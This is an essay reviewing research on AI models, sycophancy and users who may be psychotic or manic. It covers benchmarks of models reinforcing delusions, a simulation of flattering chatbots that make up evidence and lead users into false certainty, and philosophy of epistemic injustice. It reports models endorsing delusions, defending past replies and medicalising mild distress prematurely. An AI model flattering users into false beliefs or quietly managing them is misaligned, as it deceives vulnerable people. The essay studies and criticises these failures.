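Text alone carries more information than one might expect. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 clinicians, who watched videos of psychiatric interviews with a simulated patient, with ten language models, which received only the transcripts. In the mania interview, the model chosen for the main comparison rated 76 per cent of symptoms correctly, and the average clinician 68 per cent. In the schizophrenia interview, the figures were 60 and 58 per cent. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of the clinicians were early in their careers.

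The study used only three interviews, one each for mania, schizophrenia and depression, so it can't establish how models compare with clinicians in general. The interviewers also asked the questions a psychiatrist would ask. A user arguing about her rent hasn't answered those questions, and may never mention the symptoms they would uncover.

The model did badly on symptoms that a clinician has to see or hear, such as restlessness or a lack of emotional expression. It marked 63 per cent of these ratings as impossible to assess, and in the schizophrenia interview it rated none of the nine such symptoms correctly. An assistant that only reads text can't hear that someone is talking too fast to interrupt or see that she hasn't washed for a week.

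A clinician can also find out what a patient is usually like. This matters especially for mania, which is partly a change from a person's normal behaviour. Ruth's sister might say that Ruth has always sent 30 messages in a row, or that she only started last Tuesday. Old medical notes might record an earlier episode, or a drug test might detect something that explains the symptoms.

Some assistants now keep a little of this history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry relevant facts between conversations for a limited time. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not psychosis or mania, so they wouldn't help ChatGPT detect that Ruth's writing has changed since last month.

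Disorganised writing would be evidence of impairment that doesn't depend on the disputed belief, but Au Yeung and colleagues find that disorganised speech isn't prominent in reported cases of psychosis linked to chatbots. Most of these people have delusions and can still write coherently, so the assistant often has only the strange belief as evidence.

### What looks like impairment but isn't

An assistant might mistake fiction for a sincere belief, for example when a novelist asks for help with a chapter in which television presenters read the heroine's thoughts. A user may also present a sincere belief as fiction to see how the assistant reacts, and the assistant may not recognise that the belief is real. Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision to get their model to separate role-play from sincere statements, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* had to exclude jokes, figures of speech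 and hypothetical remarks.

Religious language also makes impairment hard to recognise. A woman who writes that God spoke to her this morning may be describing her prayers the way everyone at her church does.

Other false signs of impairment come from how people write. Someone working in a second language may leave out the words that connect one sentence to the next. An autistic user may write at great length about one subject and answer a rhetorical question literally. A healthy person who has just started a company may send message after message full of plans at three in the morning.

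Zhu and colleagues examined the 15 cases in which their best model's ratings were furthest from the human ratings. In about half of them, the model had treated an unusual but normal experience, such as mistrust after something bad had happened, as a symptom. They add that a model might rate a person who fears being bullied as highly suspicious, although the fear is an understandable response to being bullied. An assistant could misjudge Ruth in the same way if somebody really has been in her flat.

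Zhu and colleagues also checked whether their best model's ratings differed between groups. The share of participants it rated as having symptoms was 18 percentage points higher among non-binary people than among men. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in symptoms, and the gap in false alarm rates was only 6 points, which could be due to chance. The false alarm rate differed by 4 points between people whose first language was English and everyone else, and by no more than about 2 points between ethnic groups.

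These results are fairly reassuring, but the researchers measured errors against human ratings, so any prejudice the model shared with the raters wouldn't show up. They compared people by age, ethnicity, first language, gender and research site, but not by autism or religion.

### A flag for offering help and a flag for discounting

Developers often have good reason to accept many false alarms. *aipsy-judge* likens a crisis flag to a smoke alarm. A false alarm only means that a human reviewer takes a second look, whereas someone could die if a crisis is missed. The same reasoning applies when an assistant offers a helpline number, which Owen can ignore if he doesn't need it.

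It doesn't apply when the assistant is deciding how much weight to give a user's objection. If the assistant wrongly judged Owen to be impaired and discounted what he says about PSA tests, the mistake would harm him, and he might never find out why his arguments had stopped having any effect. An assistant therefore needs much stronger evidence of impairment to discount someone's disagreement than to ask whether they are all right.

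## Is the assistant's own judgment reliable enough to stand firm?

Whether Ruth is the assistant's peer depends on the assistant's reliability as well as hers, so even strong evidence that she is impaired is not enough to settle the question. The earlier calculations mostly started with an assistant that was 90 per cent confident, on the assumption that this confidence was justified. But if the assistant is right only six times in ten on some kind of question, an exhausted user who is also right six times in ten is its peer, and her disagreement should lower its confidence to 50 per cent.

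Assistants sometimes give in too easily and sometimes reject good corrections, and training them out of one fault can make the other worse.

### How a sycophantic chatbot can mislead a perfect reasoner

Someone who comes away from weeks of talking to a chatbot with a wild belief may not have reasoned badly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the user reasons perfectly and may still go wrong.

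The user wants to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is yes, but she starts out undecided, at 50 per cent. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 70 per cent chance that she says so and a 30 per cent chance that she voices the opposite view.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence that she can't see. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth.
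3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence to her.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' theorem, assuming that the chatbot chose at random and reported truthfully.

The model's measure of sycophancy, π, is the probability that the chatbot reports whatever will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. The chatbot does not steer her toward a conclusion chosen in advance.

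Each report multiplies or divides the simulated user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5, so she becomes 99 per cent sure of it once the reports for it outnumber those against it by 12. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy.

Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were already significantly more common when π, the level of sycophancy, was 0.1, and at π = 1 half of all users ended up certain of the falsehood. At that level, the chatbot's reports only reflected a user's own opinions back at her, so which belief she ended up with was a matter of luck. A chatbot that made things up at random also misled some users, but a sycophantic one misled more at every level above zero. A random falsehood may push a user either way, whereas a flattering one makes her more likely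 to repeat her opinion, which brings another flattering report.

Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study, SycEval, that put the rate of sycophancy in real models at 50 to 70 per cent. This probably overstates the danger, because according to *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), SycEval found the harmful kind of sycophancy, in which a model moves to a wrong answer, in only about 15 per cent of cases. But even 15 per cent is above the lowest level at which spirals became more common in the simulations.

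Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies, one of which stopped the chatbot from saying anything false but still let it choose which piece of evidence to report. This reduced the number of spirals, but the rate was still significantly raised at π = 0.1. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence points the wrong way, so the chatbot can often find something true that supports a user's mistake.

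The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be flattering her, so she estimated how often it did so as the conversation went on. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher levels, the flattery was so obvious that she stopped trusting the chatbot. With both remedies, spirals were still more common than normal from π = 0.2 upwards. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more than the one that could lie, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

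A fault in the chatbot may cause a user's false belief even when her own reasoning is sound. If Ruth became certain that her neighbour has been in her flat over weeks of talking to an assistant that kept agreeing with her, her certainty is weaker evidence of illness than if she had reached it alone. It is also weaker evidence that the neighbour has been there, because some of it came from the assistant, which had no evidence of its own about the flat.

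However, the model leaves out a lot. Its user hears about the question only from the chatbot, and she starts undecided. If she had started by giving the false belief a one in 10,000 chance, she would have needed 35 more reports for it than against it, and at first she would hardly ever have voiced it. The model is therefore a much better explanation of how a reasonable person might become sure about a neighbour than of how someone comes to believe that television presenters read thoughts. People do come to believe equally strange things, and Chandra and colleagues describe one of them, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who decided within weeks of talking to a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. But Torres was also taking ketamine, so faultless reasoning isn't the most likely explanation.

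### How often assistants go along with delusions

Au Yeung and colleagues built a benchmark of 16 scripted conversations, each 12 messages long, in which an invented user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then to a harmful plan. A language model scored the replies of eight assistants from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for agreeing with it or adding to it. The average score was 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, with 1.34. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the assistant never suggested that the user get help.

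The assistants confirmed delusions more when the user only hinted at them (average score 1.07) than when the user stated them outright (0.76). Crisis detectors also tend to miss hints, so an assistant is least likely to notice a delusion in the conversations where it is most likely to endorse one.

A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 models in November and December 2025. The messages came from a fictional man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and grew increasingly suspicious of technology. Four models never treated what he described as a possible mental health problem, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had come top in the other benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite mistake, describing his experiences in clinical terms by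 the third message, while they were still mild. Sterna and colleagues call this premature medicalisation. Each model had only one conversation, so its result might have been different on another run.

Results can also go out of date quickly. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half in the ordinary ChatGPT window and half through the API, the connection that software developers use. Two research assistants graded the replies. In the ChatGPT window, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, such as reinforcing a delusion or giving harmful advice. But GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per reply, more often than it pushed back.

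Most researchers test models only through the API, where GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as it did in the chat window. The API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August 2025, but by early October the proportions had reversed. An assistant's past test scores are therefore a poor guide to how far it should trust its own judgment today.

The most recent figures come from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026), which had newer models write the next reply in 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Of the original replies, 86 per cent showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion, but that figure is high partly because the researchers had selected harmful conversations. GPT-4o showed such behaviour in 50 per cent of its new replies, GPT-5.4 in 16 per cent,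 and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 in 70 per cent. Having GPT-5.4 reason for longer made no clear difference.

GPT-5.4 is a large improvement on GPT-4o, but it would still have gone along with these users about one time in six. Its developer has since replaced it, and none of these studies covers the models in use by the end of 2026.

### When the assistant helped to build the belief

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If those replies treated a delusion as real, a reply that does the same will fit the conversation better than one that suddenly objects. An assistant in this position can't offer an independent opinion of the belief, since its judgment partly rests on the disputed reasoning. Its continued agreement with the user is also very weak evidence for the belief, because they have been influencing each other.

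Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, measured how conversation history affects a model's replies. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a long conversation with an early version of GPT-5, which ended up helping him document evidence that the world was a simulation. In December 2025, the researchers gave five models either none of this history, the first 50 turns or all 116, and sent each model the same difficult messages. Nothing indicated to the models that another model had written the assistant's side. Human raters scored the replies for risky behaviour on a scale from 0 to 3.

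GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. When Lee asked whether it was sending thoughts into his mind, Gemini answered no if this was his first message, but yes after the full conversation. When the researchers revealed that they were testing the models, Gemini correctly listed its own failures, while GPT-4o defended its replies. Gemini could recognise the delusion, but didn't do so while taking part in Lee's story.

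Grok 4.1 Fast was risky from the start, and the history made no significant difference. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did better with the history. They treated Lee's earlier messages as evidence about his condition, and sometimes apologised for having encouraged him. But in one reply, Claude told him that his awakening was real while trying to stop him from recruiting followers. Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply to most messages, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single example.

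Moore and colleagues also found a smaller effect from longer histories, with another 100 messages of real conversation raising the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points.

Suppose an assistant agreed yesterday that Ruth's neighbour was probably getting into her flat, and today doubts it. Ruth can fairly object that the assistant has contradicted itself. The contradiction is good evidence that the assistant is unreliable on this question. Ruth's tiredness doesn't weaken that evidence, because anyone can scroll up and check it. The assistant should admit that it had no basis for agreeing, then give reasons that don't depend on anything it said before.

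### Rejecting a correction that was right

Resisting pressure improves an assistant only if it can still recognise a good correction. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both abilities in four small open models. When a model had answered a question correctly, they suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. On average, the models gave up their correct answers 17 to 74 per cent of the time. When a model had answered wrongly, the researchers showed it a reference note with evidence for the right answer, and it corrected itself in 54 to 64 per cent of cases.

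The models then received the same notes with "I think" in front, as though the user were making the claim. Every model corrected itself less often, by 7 to 15 percentage points. Some of this may be reasonable, since a reference work is usually better evidence than someone's opinion. But nothing suggested that these users were impaired. If an assistant already gives too little weight to evidence from users, discounting it further when a user seems unwell will make the error worse.

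Ma and colleagues next trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. After this training, Llama 3.1 yielded less often on one set of fact-checking questions, by 33 percentage points, but it also accepted good evidence less often, by about 50 points. Three of the four models showed this kind of trade-off on three of the four question sets. The training made the fourth model, Qwen3, yield more, although it had been the hardest to sway at the start.

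Training can sometimes avoid the trade-off. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 on both skills together, it improved at both on a set of questions about common misconceptions. But this joint training failed on at least one set of questions for every model. The researchers found that giving in to pressure and accepting evidence involve many of the same internal components, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other. These models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

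Even an objection that contains no evidence can be useful. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that a bare challenge can lead a model to correct a real mistake if it has room to reason before it answers. If Ruth writes only "that's wrong", the assistant has good reason to redo the sum but hardly any reason to change the total. It should redo the sum however tired she is, because checking takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on how well she reasoned.

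### Events the assistant hasn't heard of

Out-of-date training can mislead an assistant about ordinary news as well as famous proofs. Suppose Ruth says that a law passed last month prevents her landlord from evicting her over the rent she owes. The assistant has no record of such a law and is inclined to correct her.

If the assistant's training ended before last month, it would have no record of the law whether or not the law existed, so the missing record is no evidence against her. The assistant has only its general knowledge that housing law doesn't often change, which might make it 90 per cent confident that she is mistaken. If she would be right about a news story like this eight times in ten, even in her present state, her claim should lower that confidence to about 69 per cent. An assistant that treated the missing record as proof might stay almost certain that she was mistaken.

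Asking the same model again in a new conversation wouldn't help, since every copy lacks the same information. A search might settle the matter in seconds. If the assistant can't search, it should say when its knowledge ends and leave the question open.

The same problem could affect the assistant's argument with Owen. If he says that a medical body has changed its advice on PSA tests, he may have read something published after the assistant was trained. His use of capital letters has no bearing on whether the advice has changed.

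### What the assistant knows about each of Ruth's claims

Ruth is equally tired in all three of her original disagreements with the assistant, but the assistant's reliability varies across them even more than hers does.

| Claim | Calculating again | Searching | A fresh conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She owes £1,720 | Catches slips in the arithmetic | Can't find a payment she forgot to mention | Helps if she has worn the assistant down |
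| Presenters read her thoughts | Doesn't apply | Adds little to evidence that is already very strong | Helps if the assistant has been playing along |
| Her neighbour has been in her flat | Doesn't apply | Shows how common intrusions are, but not whether one happened here | Removes earlier agreement but adds no evidence |

If the assistant works out the rent sum on a calculator, entering the figures line by line, it might be 99.9 per cent sure that £2,520 minus £500 is £2,020. Even if Ruth were wide awake and right nine times in ten, her disagreement would lower its confidence only to about 99.1 per cent. It can therefore stand by the subtraction without deciding that she is impaired. It still has to ask her about any missing payment.

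The assistant already has strong public evidence about the presenters, but it may not use it. If it has spent an hour discussing which presenters seem friendliest to her, it may carry on, as Gemini did with Lee. It should go back to the public evidence and say plainly that it was wrong to play along.

A fresh conversation could help it do that, but the Lee experiment suggests that this depends on the model. GPT-4o and Gemini gave safer replies without the history, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer ones with it. Starting again removes the assistant's earlier mistakes, but also what Ruth has said about not sleeping. It might be better to restate the question neutrally in a new conversation, with the relevant facts but without the assistant's earlier opinions, though none of these studies tested that. The new answer also wouldn't be independent confirmation, because the same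 model can make the same error twice.

The assistant's only basis for a judgment about the flat is its general sense that intrusions are uncommon. Longer reasoning or a better model won't help, because the necessary evidence isn't in the conversation or on the internet.

The assistant therefore has little basis for standing firm on this question. It can tell Ruth that it doesn't know whether the neighbour has been in, and that it would be wrong to tell her either that he has or that he hasn't. It can also suggest ways of finding out that don't depend on its judgment or hers, such as asking the landlord who has keys, or having a friend come round to look at the lock, who could also see how she is.

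## When does discounting a user's word become unjust or condescending?

If an assistant gives Ruth's report about her neighbour less weight than the evidence warrants, it makes a mistake about the flat and may also wrong Ruth. Philosophers call one such wrong testimonial injustice. Psychiatrists and philosophers have argued for about a decade over how often doctors commit it against psychiatric patients.

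### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "testimonial injustice" in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. A hearer commits it by believing a speaker less than the evidence warrants because of prejudice against a group the speaker belongs to. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Crichton, Carel and Kidd, 2017) retells one of her examples. A white police officer stops a Black driver and asks whether the car is his. The driver truthfully says that it is, but the officer doesn't believe him because of racial prejudice.

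On Fricker's account, discounting someone's word becomes unjust when it comes from disliking a group and holding a low opinion of it whatever the evidence. She doesn't count innocent mistakes as unjust. It also isn't unjust to disbelieve a known liar. Relying on a stereotype isn't always unjust either, since many stereotypes are fairly accurate generalisations and we could hardly judge strangers without them.

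Crichton and colleagues argue that people with mental disorders are especially likely to suffer this injustice. Stereotypes of them are common and harsh, and doctors learn in training to trust scans and blood tests over what patients say, even though psychiatry has hardly any such tests. Crichton and colleagues think doctors should accept what patients say about their own desires and beliefs unless there is good reason not to.

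*Epistemic Injustice and Assessments of Delusions* (Sanati and Kyratsous, 2014) describes a case close to Ruth's. M.G., an African-Caribbean man in his late twenties, had a diagnosis of schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with episodes of mania or depression. After he threatened to attack someone, police officers thought he seemed ill and took him to a psychiatric hospital. Staff found him irritable and talking fast. He believed that the television was referring to him and that various people were persecuting him. Staff judged him acutely psychotic and detained him under the Mental Health Act when he refused treatment.

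M.G. also said that the person he had threatened had abused one of M.G.'s close relatives. The staff assumed that this was part of the same system of delusions, but it turned out to be true. Their mistake is an example of the Martha Mitchell effect.

### How one label spreads

Sanati and Kyratsous think that doubts about one belief tend to spread to everything else a patient says. A clinician correctly recognises a delusion, but then concludes that the patient is irrational in general. The patient's next statement then sounds like another symptom. Once it is recorded as a symptom, the next clinician has even more reason to doubt the patient.

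In a 2013 TED talk, Eleanor Longden describes seeing a psychiatrist when she was a student and had begun hearing voices. When one appointment ran late, she said she had to leave because she was reading the news at six. She worked for a student television station, but the psychiatrist recorded that she had a delusion of being a television newsreader. One question would have cleared this up. Longden couldn't correct the mistake at the time because the psychiatrist didn't tell her about it. A user likewise can't correct an assistant's mistake if it silently discounts what she says.

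A single delusion is weak evidence of general irrationality, because people with psychosis can often reason well about other subjects. An assistant that saved a note calling a user delusional might still doubt her word months later, when she was well and asking about a broken boiler.

### When the evidence supports doubt

The psychiatrists Brent Kious, Benjamin Lewis and Scott Kim replied to these criticisms in 2023. According to *Determining the scope of epistemic injustice within psychiatry* (2024), they agree that it is wrong to believe someone less because of race or gender, which have no bearing on a person's reliability, but argue that mental illness sometimes does affect it. They also say that critics have generalised from a handful of cases, and that ordinary standards of good practice already require psychiatrists to take a careful history and check it.

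Bortolotti (2025) quotes an example from Kious and his co-authors in *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine*. A depressed, suicidal man in an emergency department denies that he has recently tried to kill himself, but the paracetamol in his blood is close to a toxic level and he has marks around his neck. A doctor who doubts him is following the evidence. Kious and his co-authors fear that psychiatrists anxious to avoid injustice would feel obliged to believe him.

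Bortolotti replies that justice requires the hearer to be free of prejudice and to explore what someone says before rejecting it, but not to be credulous. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab takes a similar view in *Epistemic Justice and Psychiatric Clinical Practice* and also warns his colleagues against being defensive. All of them would let the doctor doubt the man with marks around his neck, so they disagree less about what justice requires than about how often psychiatrists fall short of it.

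The philosopher Edward Harcourt defends doubting some patients in *Epistemic injustice, children and mental illness* (2021). Mad in America's *Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Mental Health Encounters* summarises his argument that if a patient seems delusional now, a clinician can reasonably doubt every part of the story she is telling, though not her name. He thinks the clinician isn't prejudiced if the doubt is based on the patient's present state and how unlikely her story is, but may be if it is based on an old diagnosis.

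This rule is sensible, but applying it requires deciding which claims belong to the same story. M.G.'s doctors wrongly assumed that his accusation was part of his delusions. Before applying Harcourt's rule to Ruth's fear of her neighbour, an assistant therefore needs some evidence that the fear is linked to her belief about presenters, such as her saying that the presenters told her about him.

Harcourt also thinks that Fricker defines the injustice too narrowly. An expert who is too sure of himself can wrongly disbelieve a patient without any hostility towards patients as a group. This wider definition suits an assistant better, because nobody has to settle whether a language model can be prejudiced. If the assistant has learned from its training text that psychiatric patients are unreliable, and it ignores good evidence that a particular patient is right, that patient loses as much as if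 the assistant were prejudiced.

### Which side explains the disputed cases better

Nobody knows how common this injustice is. Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, looked for studies that measured it and found none. They complain that papers calling it widespread often cite earlier papers that merely asserted it. Byrne, Carel and colleagues (2026), in *A reply to “Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare”*, concede that there are few systematic studies, but point to research showing that many doctors hold prejudices about people with certain illnesses. One questionnaire, for example, asks clinicians whether they would attribute a mentally ill person's chest pain to the mental illness. The answers can show a risk of injustice, but not how often it happens to patients.

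The argument therefore rests mostly on short case reports, which don't all support the same side.

J.N. was a young woman who became acutely psychotic around the time her first baby was born. She said that doctors had infected the baby and were spying on her through cameras. A few days later, she accused a nurse of sleeping with her partner, and said she could tell from the nurse's tone of voice that the nurse was phoning him. The staff thought this was delusional jealousy, but her partner really was involved with another woman. As Harcourt and Kious point out, J.N. was very ill, her accusation against the nurse was false, and a tone of voice is hardly evidence of an affair. *Determining the scope of epistemic injustice within psychiatry* adds that the staff did nothing wrong if they doubted her but went on to ask her partner. Her being partly right can't settle whether the staff were unjust,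 because they didn't know it when they doubted her.

The case of a young man on an acute psychiatric ward in Munich is more evenly balanced. He said he was related to the Soviet leader of the day. The consultant took this as a grandiose delusion, but it was true. Nielsen and colleagues suggest this may have been an innocent error, and it was certainly reasonable to doubt him. But Crichton and colleagues write that the consultant also took the claim as evidence of a psychotic illness, and they mention no other symptom. If he had no others, the consultant had good reason to doubt his story but much less reason to diagnose him.

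Critics of psychiatry have a better case in another of Crichton's examples. A young man stood near the edge of a high cliff for about an hour before passers-by called the police. He agreed to go into hospital and stay there, but staff didn't trust him to stay and had him detained. His notes showed that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, had often been to the same cliff, and had stayed in hospital voluntarily several times. A tribunal ended the detention. His word deserved more weight than the staff gave it, because his record supported it.

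The critics also explain M.G.'s case better. Being related to a Soviet leader is extremely rare, but having a relative who has been abused is not, so his claim wasn't improbable in itself. Still, the staff might have been right to detain him even if they had believed him, because a man who threatens violence is no less dangerous when his grievance is real.

### Discounting the wrong claims

Suppose Ruth's state justifies treating her report about the neighbour as 70 per cent reliable, but the assistant treats it as 50 per cent reliable. The assistant is simply giving her report too little weight, and could correct this by learning more about how sleeplessness affects people.

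An assistant can also be right about how reliable someone is on average and still doubt the wrong things. Commenting on Aftab's article, the psychiatrist Ronald Pies imagines a delirious patient who insists that there is a lion in the emergency room. Nobody should believe him about the lion, but his delirium alone is no reason to doubt him when he says that he feels sick or that a nurse was rude to him. Suppose he makes ten statements and only the two about lions are false. A doctor who treats every statement as 80 per cent likely to be true has the right average, but trusts the statements about lions far too much and the others too little.

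Bortolotti thinks a listener needs stronger reasons to challenge people's reports of their own feelings than to challenge their other claims, because people can usually claim some authority about how things feel to them. She discusses two recordings from British emergency departments. In one, a student called Robert says he feels miserable and suicidal. The practitioner points out that he sometimes smiles, and asks about his plans for the evening. In the other, Gemma, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, says she feels unable to eat. The practitioner asks whether she is trying to have whatever she fancies.

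Within three months Robert had returned to the emergency department twice, once after an overdose, and Gemma had lost so much weight that she qualified for a diagnosis of anorexia. Bortolotti doesn't say that better listening would have prevented this. Two conversations that researchers picked out as problematic also can't show how practitioners usually behave.

*Determining the scope of epistemic injustice within psychiatry* draws a related distinction between facts doctors can check, such as who a patient's relatives are or whether her partner is unfaithful, and what it is like to be her, on which she is the best source. An assistant therefore has good reason to doubt that presenters can read Ruth's thoughts, but no reason to doubt that she feels watched. Her authority covers whether she feels clear-headed, but not whether her reasoning is sound.

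### Engaging with a person and managing one

An assistant can give every claim the right weight and still treat the user badly. Suppose Ruth explains that a presenter mentioned rain just as she was thinking about rain. The assistant rightly gives this almost no weight as evidence that presenters read thoughts. But it replies only that this sounds very hard, and asks whether she has had anything to drink today. When she repeats her point, it asks whether there is someone she could call.

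In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguishes engaging with people from managing them. We ordinarily argue with other people, resent them and feel grateful to them, but we may take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards someone who is severely disturbed. Russell explains that we then see the person as an object of social policy and not as someone to reason with. Strawson says that you may talk to such a person and even negotiate with him, but "you cannot reason with him" (quoted in Open University teaching material).

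Strawson was writing about blame, and thought it right to stop blaming people too disturbed to be responsible for their actions. But his contrast between engaging with people and managing them also applies to belief. We engage with Ruth when we treat what she says about the rain as a reason, good or bad, and answer it. If we treat it as a sign of her condition and choose whatever reply will calm her down, we are managing her.

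Discounting Ruth's word can wrong her even though presenters can't read her thoughts. She has offered a reason, and there is a good answer to it. Presenters talk about the weather constantly, so anyone who watches for hours will sometimes be thinking about rain when they mention it. If the assistant keeps this answer to itself, it has decided for her that she couldn't follow it. That decision is often wrong, because about half of people with delusions accept that they could be mistaken. Withholding the answer is also slightly deceptive, because Ruth thinks she is in a discussion that the assistant has already given up on.

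Managing someone isn't always wrong. If Ruth were standing on a window ledge, getting her inside would matter more than the argument about rain. And if she had heard the answer nine times, a tenth would probably do no good. Harcourt points out that patients during a delusion often want to be listened to more than they want to be believed. That is a good reason to ask Ruth how frightened she is. But if she asks outright whether the assistant believes her, a sympathetic remark doesn't answer the question.

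Strawson also noticed that we sometimes take the objective attitude towards people who are well, to escape the strain of dealing with them. An assistant is more likely to take this attitude towards Owen than towards Ruth, because Owen is rude.

### When a wrongly dismissed report is costly

Elyn Saks, a law professor with schizophrenia, has written about going to an emergency room with an unusually severe headache. She was bleeding around the brain, but when the doctor learned she had schizophrenia, he didn't examine her properly.

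The harm that would follow from ignoring a true report of illness or abuse doesn't make the report more likely to be true. Cases like this therefore don't show that hearers should need stronger evidence of impairment before they discount such a report. The stakes should affect how an assistant acts on its estimate of whether the report is true, but not the estimate itself.

Suppose a psychotic user says that her carer hits her. If ignoring a true report would be 20 times as bad as following up a false one, the assistant should follow up any report that has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being true. Even if the user's illness lowers that chance from 60 per cent to 20, the assistant should still help her find someone to speak to. In a case like this, discounting her word can be correct without changing what the assistant should do.

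Mental illness can also make a report of abuse more likely to be true. In *Prevalence and risk of violence against adults with disabilities*, Hughes, Bellis and colleagues (2012) estimated that about 24 per cent of adults with a mental illness had recently been victims of violence. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rate for other people is 8 per cent, and that a report multiplies the odds of violence by 20 if the person is well but only by six if they are ill. The chance that the report is true is then 63 per cent for the well person and 65 per cent for the ill one. An assistant that allowed only for the ill person's lower reliability would wrongly judge their report much less likely to be true.

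The assistant can follow up on an accusation without deciding who is guilty, for example by suggesting a doctor, a friend or a helpline. Ruth's neighbour may be innocent, and it would have been disastrous to encourage M.G. to attack the man he accused.

Sometimes one more question is enough to avoid dismissing someone unfairly. Nielsen and colleagues agree with a doctor who complained that patients mention irrelevant things, such as their elbow hurting when they eat lettuce. Byrne and colleagues reply that leafy vegetables contain a lot of nickel, and that people with a particular kind of nickel allergy can get joint pain from eating them.

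When a mistake could do serious harm, the assistant has reason to require strong evidence before giving the user's word less weight in its response, especially if its grounds for thinking the user is ill are shaky. The risk of harm doesn't justify pretending that a report is more credible than it is.

### The legal presumption of capacity

Doctors and carers face a similar problem when they have to decide whether a patient can make her own choices, and English law has dealt with it for decades. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, they must assume that an adult has capacity unless someone shows that she probably lacks it. Before treating her as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help her, such as explaining the choice in simpler words. They can't infer incapacity merely from a diagnosis, her appearance or the way she behaves.

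The Act also ties capacity to a particular decision at a particular time. Someone lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate her choice. She only has to retain the information long enough to decide. Ruth might be unable to weigh a new tenancy agreement tonight but still able to decide whether to phone her sister.

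An unwise choice isn't enough to show that a person lacks the capacity to decide. Otherwise a doctor could treat any refusal of her advice as proof that the patient lacked capacity, and overrule him. Christensen's Independence principle rules out the same circular reasoning.

In 1993, before the Act, a judge ruled that a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia was entitled to refuse an amputation. The man, known in court as C, was a patient at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, and had a delusion that he had been an internationally famous doctor. He had gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon put his chance of surviving without an amputation at 15 per cent, though he did survive and kept his foot. The judge found that C understood the information, believed it and had weighed it.

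The law is about decisions rather than facts, so an assistant can't simply copy it. The judge respected C's choice without believing that he had been a famous doctor. Similarly, Ruth is entitled to change her locks if her tenancy allows it, but this doesn't make it more likely that her neighbour has a key. The presumption protects psychiatric inpatients even though a large minority of them lack the capacity to decide about their treatment, so it isn't a claim about probability.

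An assistant can still borrow the procedure. It can start by treating a user as competent and require specific evidence before doubting her on a specific question. It can also try to make the question easier before concluding that she can't answer it.

### How therapists discuss a delusion

Therapists who use cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis have to disagree with people about delusions without driving them away. They usually neither endorse the belief nor flatly contradict it. A therapist might ask Ruth when she first noticed the presenters responding to her, what makes her most sure of it, and whether anything has ever made her doubt it. They would then list other possible explanations and look for a way to compare them. For example, they could agree on how many mentions of giraffes to expect in ten news bulletins if the presenters could hear her thoughts, and how many if they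 couldn't. Ruth would then think hard about a giraffe during the bulletins and count the mentions.

The therapist treats Ruth as someone who can weigh evidence, so this is engagement in Strawson's sense. It also tests her belief in a way that could show it to be wrong. Asking questions isn't enough by itself. GPT-5 also examined evidence with Lee, the invented user who thought the world was a simulation, but only evidence on one side.

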